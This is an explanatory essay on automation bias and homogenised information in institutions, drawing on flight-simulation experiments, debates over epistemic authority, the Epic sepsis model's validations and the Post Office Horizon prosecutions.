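# Automation bias, deference to machines and homogenised information in institutions

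## What automation bias and homogenised information are

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the lack of one, even when other available evidence contradicts it. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. It now matters in courts, hospitals, police forces and benefit offices, where staff increasingly decide cases with the help of risk scores, suggested diagnoses or machine-written summaries. Homogenised information is a separate problem in which texts, ideas or evidence from different people or organisations become more alike, which can happen simply because they all consult the same system.

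The standard example of automation bias is a simulated engine fire. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared how airline crews handled an engine shutdown with electronic checklists and with the traditional paper one. The electronic checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of the pilots followed this advice even though other cockpit indicators contradicted it, while 25% made the same mistake with paper.

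Those percentages probably rest on a handful of crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991), by two of the same researchers, describes a NASA simulation in which twelve airline crews tried two electronic checklists and a paper one. The 1992 paper compares the same three types of checklist and very likely draws on the same simulation. If four crews flew with each type, 75% means three crews and 25% means one. With so few crews, chance alone would produce a split at least as unfavourable to the electronic checklist about one time in four. The engine fire therefore illustrates the problem well but is weak evidence of how common it is.

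### Errors of commission and omission

A commission error happens when a person acts on a wrong automated output, for example by shutting down the wrong engine. An omission error happens when the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a pilot on autopilot may fail to notice that the aircraft is drifting off its altitude, even though the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan. In a benefit office, stopping an honest claimant's payments because of a false fraud alert would be a commission error, while passing a forged payslip because no alert appeared would be an omission error.

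*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a larger experiment that gives firmer numbers for both. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge ran into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six.

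Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students followed the aid's six false instructions 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who worked alone. On average, they made about eleven more correct responses where the aid was right and about six fewer where it failed. At those rates, the advantage would disappear if the aid failed on roughly one event in five and students relied on it as before. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and nobody's life or income depended on the gauges, so the exact percentages should not be applied to a hospital or a court. But the same pattern can occur in an institution, where a system may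 improve average accuracy even though staff make errors they would have avoided without it.

Automation bias is closely related to complacency, in which people detect fewer malfunctions when automation is running than when they do the task by hand. Complacency overlaps heavily with omission errors, and some researchers treat it and automation bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject or discount algorithmic advice that is better than their own judgment, often after they have seen the algorithm make a mistake. Both tendencies can exist in one office, even in one person. The override rate, meaning the share of cases in which a human decides against the system, is therefore of little use unless someone checks whether the overrides were right.

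### Where the idea came from

Concern about automation bias predates the term. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process leaves its operator with the hardest part of the job, which is to watch a system that rarely fails and take over when it does, using skills that have faded from lack of practice. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working at NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Illinois at Chicago, named automation bias and developed experimental methods for studying it during the 1990s. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting automation that would have helped). Most of this early work attributed the errors to divided attention, because pilots do many things at once. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and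 colleagues cite, also found automation bias in single tasks, including reading scans for cancer and interpreting heart traces, so the research may also apply to a caseworker reading one file at a time.

### Saving effort, or trusting too much

Researchers have offered two main explanations for automation bias. One is that people tend to spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can, so they use an automated cue as a shortcut. Mosier and her colleagues described this in 1998 as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A machine's recommendation gives people a reason to stop looking for information, even if they do not believe the machine is especially clever.

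The other explanation is overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. A 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues found that most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human assistant before they had seen either at work. An explanation of why the aid might go wrong increased participants' trust in it, even though they had been told that it made twice as many errors as they did.

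Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with a paper version of the engine fire. Seventy students read that their flight computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. They then made 18 choices in which the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the airport varied. If people discount contrary evidence because a computer disagrees with it, the students should have leaned towards the computer, but their average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). Most followed whichever source was more reliable. A version about a car engine, with 69 other students, gave an average of −0.01. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the flight experiments came from failing to check, which favours the effort explanation.

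The test is less decisive than it looks, because overtrust is a mistake about how reliable the machine is, and the scenarios prevented that mistake by stating the reliability. Few officials have such a figure for the case they are handling. The averages also obscured a split in the aircraft scenario, where one cluster of students leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges. In Skitka's own flight experiment, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges, made more errors of both kinds.

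In later work by Skitka and her colleagues, belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted whether people obeyed it when the contrary information was in plain view. When that information took work to find, attention and effort mattered much more. Which explanation matters more therefore probably depends on how hard it is to check the computer, and that varies between offices. Putting the contrary evidence on the same screen should help people who skip a laborious check, but people who have read the evidence and still prefer the machine need to learn how often it is wrong. Alberdi et al. (2009) warned that the word "over-reliance" encourages the wrong remedy, because it leads managers to focus on training and new procedures when some of the causes lie elsewhere.

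### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias by what the person did with the evidence. In weak automation bias, someone follows the output without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, someone attends to that evidence and follows the output anyway. They regard weak bias as a form of negligence. Strong bias involves epistemic deference, which means accepting a claim because of its source rather than one's own assessment of the evidence.

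A 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues has been cited as an example of weak bias. In it, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% compared with no advice. This was partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

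One example of strong bias comes from a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues. Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, both on their own and with an AI recommendation. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own figure in favour of a recommendation that contradicted it. The change improved 29 of those estimates. In the other 38, or about 7% of all assisted estimates, it replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one, which the study counts as automation bias. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

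The 7% alone does not show overtrust, because anyone who sometimes defers to an imperfect adviser will occasionally give up a right answer, even if deferring is the better policy overall. A better test is to compare the two kinds of changed answer. These experts went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The pathologists may also have switched when they felt unsure of themselves, which would be sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that whether trust is well calibrated depends on what the system can actually do, however confident or hesitant the user feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant high-risk, and the officer defers to it even though he knows it learned from data containing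 too few people of this kind. His hesitation explains his decision but does not justify it, because he had a specific reason to distrust this score. The argument holds for the loan officer because of what he knew about the system, but it does not show that the pathologists knew anything comparable. How much deference a system has earned is a broader question that has to be addressed separately.

A clearer case comes from a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024. Participants saw another player's record, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves, with or without advice. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same encouragement from a supposed human expert had no significant effect. These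 participants had drawn the right conclusion from the evidence, yet some abandoned it because the advice was labelled as AI. A game between strangers is very different from a courtroom, but the result shows that strong bias exists.

A reviewer with no time to check fits neither description well. If a benefits officer has 90 seconds for each file and the payslip that would clear the claimant is several screens away, she may confirm a fraud alert without ever seeing the payslip. She has not neglected a check she could realistically have made, nor has she weighed the payslip and deferred to the machine. For a case to count as automation bias, Jovchevski and colleagues require that a person in that role could have recognised the contrary information with a proper effort. Information that is technically available but would take unreasonable time or effort to find does not count. They discuss reports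 that Israeli military analysts approved targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender after a few seconds each. They argue that, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than from automation bias.

If a reviewer had too little time to check a file, the fault lies with whoever set the workload rather than with her. The records don't show this, because an approval from an officer who was short of time looks the same as one from a colleague who had an hour and never opened the file. An investigator therefore has to find out how long each review took, what the reviewer could see, and what she opened.

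### When several offices repeat one opinion

The second problem, homogenised information, arises when many people use the same machine. For example, a benefit office, a housing association and a bank might all buy the same fraud score, which has confused one man's record with that of someone who shares his name. If all three turn him down, a tribunal that later reads his file may take their agreement as strong evidence against him, even though they all relied on the same mistaken score.

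The tribunal can greatly overestimate the odds of fraud if it treats repeated flags from one system as independent evidence. Suppose the score flags 90% of fraudsters and 10% of honest applicants. One flag then multiplies the odds of fraud by nine. Three flags from systems whose errors are independent multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, but three flags from one system reading the same data still multiply them only by nine. Real systems usually fall between these extremes because separate products often share data or components, so the extent to which their errors coincide needs to be measured.

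Prose can also become homogenised. If three caseworkers use the same language model to summarise their interviews, the summaries may stress the same details in the same phrases, even if the interviews differed a good deal. A reader may mistake this similarity for corroboration when it exists only because the same model wrote all three.

Adding people does not necessarily restore a second opinion. Skitka ran another flight experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Both members of each pair were responsible for spotting events, but the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind than the students working alone. Distraction may be part of the reason, since the co-pilots also had sums to do. But both students were also watching the same aid, and a second person helps little if both wait for the aid to prompt them.

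Automation bias and shared systems do most harm together. If every office used the same faulty score but staff checked each case against their own evidence, they would catch many of the errors. If staff deferred to their systems but each office had a different one, the mistakes would fall on different people, and a claimant refused by one office might succeed at the next. When staff defer to a shared system, the same error can affect a person at every office. Suppose reviewers in each of three offices accept a wrong output 20% of the time, independently of each other. All three will then accept a shared error in 1 case out of 125. If they accept wrong outputs 65% of the time, as the students in Skitka's study did with false instructions, all three will accept a shared error in more than a quarter of cases. Once a bank's refusal goes into the file that a benefit office reads, the reviewers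 no longer fail independently, and the true figure will be higher.

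## Deciding how much deference a system has earned

A caseworker who accepts 98% of a system's outputs may simply be using an excellent system, so following a machine most of the time is not in itself a fault. Jovchevski and colleagues describe two philosophical accounts of bias that differ on whether a bias is necessarily a fault. On the functional account, a bias is an assumption that narrows the possibilities when the evidence leaves several open, and it may be harmless or even necessary. On the norm-theoretic account, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine standard of correctness. Only the second account makes sense of calling someone's reliance on a machine a fault, so an investigator needs a standard to judge that reliance against.

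A workable standard is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong, as far as the reviewer's information allows. That limit is there because a reviewer cannot be blamed for accepting a wrong output that looked exactly like the right ones. People give an output unearned authority when they give it more weight than its tested reliability on the cases at hand supports. The standard doesn't settle what a reviewer should do with her own view of a case when the system is usually more accurate than she is, a question philosophers have also debated about human experts.

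### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

According to the preemption view, an authority's word replaces one's own reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for authorities that tell people what to do, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. On her view, a patient who has read up on her symptoms should set that reading aside once a competent doctor gives a diagnosis. On the total evidence view, which Jennifer Lackey and others defend, the diagnosis is one reason, perhaps a very strong one, that the patient weighs against everything else she knows.

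The main argument for preemption is based on track records. If the doctor is right 90% of the time and the patient 80%, the patient does best by always adopting the doctor's view. If she compromises by overriding the doctor in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right 85% of the time.

Another argument concerns the patient's own evidence. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann describes a man who sees widgets that look red and then learns that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but he can no longer tell from their appearance. Philosophers call such information an undercutting defeater. In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann argue that an authority's belief undercuts a layperson's own evidence in the same way, because she has good reason to think that the belief results from a better evaluation of the evidence she already has. If she also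 weighed that evidence herself, she would be counting it twice.

Lackey objects that preemption leaves people unable to reject an expert's absurd claims, such as a doctor's advice to take 4,000 pills an hour. Grundmann replies that an expert's word displaces only reasons from the expert's field. A patient needs no medical training to see that 4,000 pills an hour is more than one a second. Grundmann accepts that a layperson whose only reasons come from within the field should defer even to a claim that strikes her as obviously false. In his example, a beginner in logic who thinks an argument is plainly invalid should still believe the instructor who says it is valid.

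Grundmann also assumes that an expert has typically considered all the relevant evidence, including whatever the layperson has. This is often true of a doctor who has examined the patient, but not of a fraud score calculated from six database fields when the caseworker also has a letter explaining the claimant's income. The argument from double counting gives the caseworker no reason to ignore that letter, because it wasn't used to calculate the score.

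### Artificial epistemic authorities

Lange (2025) applies this debate to machines in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggesting that some AI systems are "artificial epistemic authorities", meaning they are demonstrably reliable and better placed than their users to answer questions in a particular domain. Some philosophers reject this label, and *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions are. An institution doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it has to know how often a system's outputs are right either way.

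Lange argues against AI preemptionism, the view that a user should replace her own reasons with an AI system's output. Even a reliable system can miss something the user knows, and its good statistics may lead her to assume that it has already accounted for her reasons. Users may also keep relying on a bad system, because a machine shows fewer signs of going wrong than a person, who may hesitate or contradict herself. Lange adds that a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis loses her grounds for the belief and often gets no new ones.

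In Lange's alternative, the user defers by default but withholds deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A defender of preemption can answer much of this. The system's track record already includes its oversights, so if it still outperforms the reviewer, its occasional errors are no reason to override it. She also doesn't need to understand how it works, just as she doesn't need to understand how a thermometer works if she has checked it against a better one. The worry about getting stuck with a bad system is mostly about how to identify an authority, which Lange himself distinguishes from how much weight to give an authority once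 identified.

The best reply challenges the last of Lange's exceptions. A reviewer who disagrees with a system can nearly always find something the system might have overlooked. If every such possibility entitles her to override the system, she will end up relying on her own judgment in ordinary cases, where it is worse than the system's. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrower preemption thesis that allows rational disagreement with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

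In practice, this is close to Lange's position, because he too says the user should defer outright unless one of his exceptions applies. An institution then mainly needs to know how reliably its reviewers can recognise an exception.

### When the reviewer and the system disagree

Suppose a reviewer and a system each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claim is fraudulent. On ordinary cases the system is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one is right. The system alone is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the reviewer alone in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. They therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the system is right in 69% of those disagreements (18/26).

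In a group of cases that the reviewer can recognise, such as claimants whose wages arrive irregularly from several short jobs, the system might be right only 60% of the time and the reviewer 85%. They would disagree in 43% of these cases, and the system would be right in 21% of the disagreements.

| Per 100 cases | Ordinary cases | Irregular wages |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 51 |
| Only the system right | 18 | 9 |
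| Only the reviewer right | 8 | 34 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 6 |

If 100 files in every 1,000 involve irregular wages, the reviewer makes 870 correct decisions by always following the system and 805 by always using her own judgment. She makes 895 if she follows the system on ordinary files and uses her own judgment on the irregular ones. The extra 25 come entirely from knowing which files are irregular, since overriding the system on ordinary files would make her less accurate.

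She can gain from overriding the system without recognising every irregular file, but false alarms reduce the gain. On average, she adds 0.25 of a correct decision by deciding an irregular file herself and loses 0.10 by deciding an ordinary one. If she spots 80 of the 100 irregular files, she gains 20 correct decisions, but she loses all 20 if she also treats 200 of the 900 ordinary files as exceptions. With more false alarms than that, she would do better never to override the system, as the defender of preemption feared.

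Her confidence may also help to identify exceptions where an override is justified, provided that someone has tested how often she is right when she feels certain. Suppose she is right on 95% of the ordinary files where she feels certain, and the system is right on 90% of them. The system would then be right in only 32% of their disagreements on those files.

The example also makes the philosophical dispute measurable. Under both views, the reviewer should act on the system's answer in ordinary files, but how confident she should be in it differs. Under strict preemption, she should be 90% confident whether or not she agreed with the system. Under the total evidence view, she should be 97% confident if she agreed and 69% if she disagreed, which is correct when errors are independent. If her opinion added nothing to the system's output, as Constantin and Grundmann's argument supposes, the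 system would also be right in 90% of disagreements, and she and the system would disagree in only 12.5% of cases.

An office can find out which description fits by having someone re-examine a sample of disagreements without knowing which answer came from the machine. The result could change the office's procedures, since an office might reasonably act on a finding that is 90% likely to be correct but want a second look at one that is 69% likely.

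### Testing the system on the institution's own cases

All of these calculations depend on accuracy figures that an institution has to measure. It can't infer them from a large customer base or from a legal presumption that a machine was working properly. Published claims that AI outperforms professionals also need checking. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which only a tiny fraction of the studies claiming that AI surpassed clinicians had a design that could support the claim.

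A system earns authority by being accurate on the institution's own cases. Someone independent of the vendor should measure that accuracy, report it separately for different groups of people and cases, and repeat the measurement over time. The history of the Epic Sepsis Model shows why each of these requirements matters.

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic medical records, released a model in 2018 that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system.

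Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model scored 0.63. Internal documents and other data from Epic gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

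At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert was most likely to help.

One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis began, based on billing codes. He thought that definition was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. A vendor's figure can therefore be calculated correctly without measuring what a hospital needs to know.

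The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a further problem, found in a later study of 77,000 adults at the same health system. The model ranked patients with sepsis above other patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% for scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was relying on tests and treatments ordered by doctors who already suspected sepsis. If so, an alert that agrees with the doctor is not independent evidence, and the 97% confidence in the worked example would be far too high.

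### What has changed since

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers measured it against the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, so the predictions did not simply reflect doctors' suspicions. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results broadly supported the vendor. According to Epic, however, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original as of August 2025, while 95 had the new version.

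The improvement may be slightly overstated. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the new model's alerts could have prompted them to do both. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, so the alerts probably had little effect on the count. A hospital can avoid the problem by first recording a model's scores without showing them to staff.

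The same score also meant different things at different hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. All four health systems had already retrained the model on their own patients, but they still needed to test it locally.

Overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on the hardest cases. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version silently on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who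 went home without being admitted, and including them made the model's task easier because very few had sepsis. The AUC was 0.95 for patients triaged as less urgent and 0.74 for those needing immediate care. Weekly checks found no decline in performance during the roughly six-month study.

The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study of the second version, tested without local retraining at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUC was 0.86 for patients aged 34 to 69 but 0.75 for those over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. A nurse who knows this has evidence for treating older patients' scores with more caution.

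Tuttle and colleagues also found that accuracy depended heavily on whether they counted patients or predictions. When they used each patient's highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed predictions hour by hour, asking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Counting by patient ignores earlier false alerts in patients who later develop sepsis. Staff still have to respond to those alerts, so the hourly figures are a better guide to how much trust a single alert deserves.

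The right amount of deference also depends on what the output is supposed to justify. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four systems in the larger study, about 2% of patients had sepsis, compared with 20% of those flagged at the 60% threshold. An alert was therefore a good reason to examine a patient but a poor reason to diagnose sepsis, since four out of five flagged patients did not have it. About 99% of unflagged patients were free of sepsis, but this was mainly because sepsis is rare. The model still missed 40% of the patients who had it, so a doctor who stops looking for sepsis because no alert has appeared is relying on the model too much.

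Even a good local test needs a reliable way to establish the right answer. In the Mass General Brigham study, the same model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. Benefit offices face a harder problem, because they may never learn whether a claimant they refused was honest. If an office counts every unappealed refusal as correct, a system can appear accurate simply because people gave up. To measure the system's accuracy, staff who have not seen its output would have to reinvestigate a random sample of claims, including claims it did not flag.

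## Finding where a machine's output gets its authority

Testing shows how much weight a system's outputs deserve, but an institution's rules can give them more. A benefits officer may doubt a fraud alert and confirm it anyway, because confirming takes one click and rejecting it takes a memo to her manager. To find out why an office acts on a system's outputs, an investigator can follow one output from the screen to the final decision, asking at each step who has to justify what and what happens if nobody acts.

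Suppose a vendor's software gives a claimant a high fraud score, which suspends his payments automatically. An officer confirms the suspension without giving reasons. The office then writes to the claimant, who has 14 days to prove that he was entitled to the money. If he doesn't reply, the past payments become a debt. If he appeals, the tribunal sees a score and an officer's confirmation, which look like two findings against him. Nobody has had to show that the score was right. The vendor left the checking to the office, the officer left it to the claimant, and the tribunal may assume that the officer did it.

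An output can gain authority in at least seven ways that have nothing to do with its accuracy:

| Source of authority | How it adds weight | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Legal presumption | A court assumes the system worked unless someone produces contrary evidence | Who holds that evidence |
| Burden of proof | The person affected has to disprove the output | Whether he can get the records he needs |
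| Default | The output takes effect if nobody acts | What happens to a file that nobody opens |
| Reasons only for overrides | Agreeing is free and disagreeing takes work | What staff must write in each case |
| Time per case | Staff can't finish a proper check | How long a check takes, and how long staff have |
| Fear of blame | Following the system feels safer than departing from it | Whom managers have disciplined, and for what |
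| Vendor's reputation | People take a well-known name as proof of quality | What the contract guarantees |

A machine's output usually gets its authority from several sources at once. Say an officer has a seven-hour day and a target of 70 files. Accepting an output takes her five minutes, and rejecting one takes 25 because she has to write up her reasons. Accepting everything would take 350 minutes. Each rejection adds 20 minutes, so she has time for three. If the system is wrong on one file in ten, she will see seven wrong outputs a day. Even if she recognises all seven, she has to let four through or miss her target. She will then have agreed with the system on 96% of files, which a manager could easily mistake for trust.

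A rule that requires reasons only for overrides can still be sensible, since an office may want to stop staff from replacing a good system's answers with hunches. Kentucky adopted such a rule for bail in 2011. Defendants rated low or moderate risk were presumed eligible for release without money bail, and judges had to give a reason for departing from that presumption. The effect of such a rule depends on how much work it adds to an override. Writing a two-word reason takes a judge very little time, but getting a manager's signature may take a caseworker half an hour.

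Fear of blame can also give a machine's output authority. If an officer rejects a fraud alert and the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, there is a record that she overruled a warning. If she accepts a false alert, the harm falls on a claimant who may never appeal, and she can say that she followed procedure. She may therefore defer to the system even when she trusts her own judgment more.

A vendor's reputation is weak evidence too. The first Epic sepsis model was much less accurate at Michigan than the company's figures indicated. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, writing for the Bar Council, points to the gap between how people regard software and what its makers will promise. CrowdStrike, a security company whose software crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, sold it "as-is" and without a warranty. Such a disclaimer limits the company's liability and doesn't show that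 the product is bad. But an office that relies on a vendor's name should know that the vendor may have declined, in writing, to guarantee the output.

### How Horizon's shortfalls became prosecutions

The Post Office Horizon scandal involved ordinary accounting software, with no machine learning or risk scores. The Post Office began installing Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its British branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who run local post offices under contract, used it to record sales, pension payments and other transactions. Horizon used these records to calculate how much cash and stock each branch should have. The sub-postmaster counted what was there, and if the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

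A shortfall could mean that somebody had stolen money or made a mistake at the counter, or that the software had duplicated a transaction and made its own figure too high. The Post Office treated it as missing money. Its contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office demanded repayment unless they could explain the loss. In the first of his 2019 judgments in *Bates v Post Office*, a group action by about 550 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser held that the contract didn't put the burden of explaining losses on sub-postmasters.

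Horizon's screens made disagreement harder. From 2005, a sub-postmaster who wanted to start a new trading period had to make up any shortfall Horizon showed or accept it as a debt to settle later. The system had no button to dispute the figure. He could ring a helpline, but he still had to complete the accounts to keep trading. Some sub-postmasters entered cash they didn't have, hoping the error would correct itself. The Post Office could then charge them with false accounting, even where it had no evidence that anyone had taken money.

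The Post Office charged Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, with stealing about £36,000. Its own investigator had reported finding no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge on terms that included repaying the money and not blaming Horizon. Her guilty plea then looked like further proof that Horizon's figures were right.

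Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors brought more than 900 cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office brought about 700 of them, using the right of any person or company in England and Wales to bring a private prosecution. It was therefore the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it could take a case to court without first satisfying any outside body about its evidence.

Some sub-postmasters objected. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang for help 91 times about shortfalls that eventually came to about £25,000. When the Post Office sued him, the judge held in 2007 that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He couldn't, and the judge concluded that Horizon was working properly and the shortfall was real. The order to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. Others later said helpline staff had told them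 nobody else had the problem, so each went to court as a lone complainant against a national system.

At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, the defence challenged Horizon. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for records of its faults but received only some of them. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. A Post Office lawyer told colleagues he hoped the case would "dissuade other defendants from jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". Computer Weekly, the publisher of *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, had already reported the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. The Post Office took the growing number of complaints as evidence that sub-postmasters were using the same excuse, though a shared fault could equally have explained them.

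Horizon's accounts were mostly correct, but that couldn't show whether a particular shortfall was a theft or a software fault. If faulty software caused large false shortfalls at 10 of 10,000 branches in one year, and dishonest sub-postmasters caused real ones at another 10, the software would have worked properly at 99.9% of branches, yet half of the shortfalls would be false. A prosecutor who reasons that the system nearly always works, so this sub-postmaster is nearly certainly a thief, has used the wrong percentage. He needs to know what share of reported shortfalls the software caused, and he can only find out by investigating shortfalls without assuming that they are thefts.

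In his second judgment, in December 2019, Fraser found that software errors could create apparent shortfalls and had done so many times. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including those of Hamilton and Misra. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a figure from an unreliable system as a definite loss and leaving defendants to show there had been none. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

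The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money resisting the group action, according to Computer Weekly. The argument continues over Capture, an earlier accounting program that branches ran from floppy disks and that also led to convictions. The Post Office opposed the first Capture appeal. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reported that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe.

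### The presumption that computers work

The law of evidence favoured the Post Office. In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time unless there is evidence that it wasn't, which lawyers call a rebuttable presumption.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to keep a computer-produced document out of evidence unless the party relying on it could show that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. That party also had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly in a way that affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that the section served no useful purpose, and Parliament repealed it in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. Since the repeal took effect in 2000, the courts have applied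 a common-law presumption, developed for mechanical instruments, that the machine was working properly.

The Law Commission foresaw that a defendant might know nothing about how the machine worked. Its answer, quoted in *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze), was that in such cases it "could therefore take very little for the presumption to be rebutted". Once a defendant had raised a real doubt, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was reliable. The Commission and most of the people it consulted thought this would work fairly.

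In the Horizon cases, defendants usually had only their own word that the figures were wrong, and courts gave that little weight against a computer. Fujitsu's record of known errors would have been better evidence, but defendants couldn't see it and might not have known it existed. Bentham's Gaze adds that software bugs can look like normal operation, so the people using a system may have nothing unusual to report. The Law Commission's safeguard depended on judges accepting very little evidence as enough, and in these cases they generally didn't.

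The government has explained the miscarriages of justice differently. When the Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, its announcement, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, attributed them to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and changing the presumption wouldn't stop a party from misleading a court.

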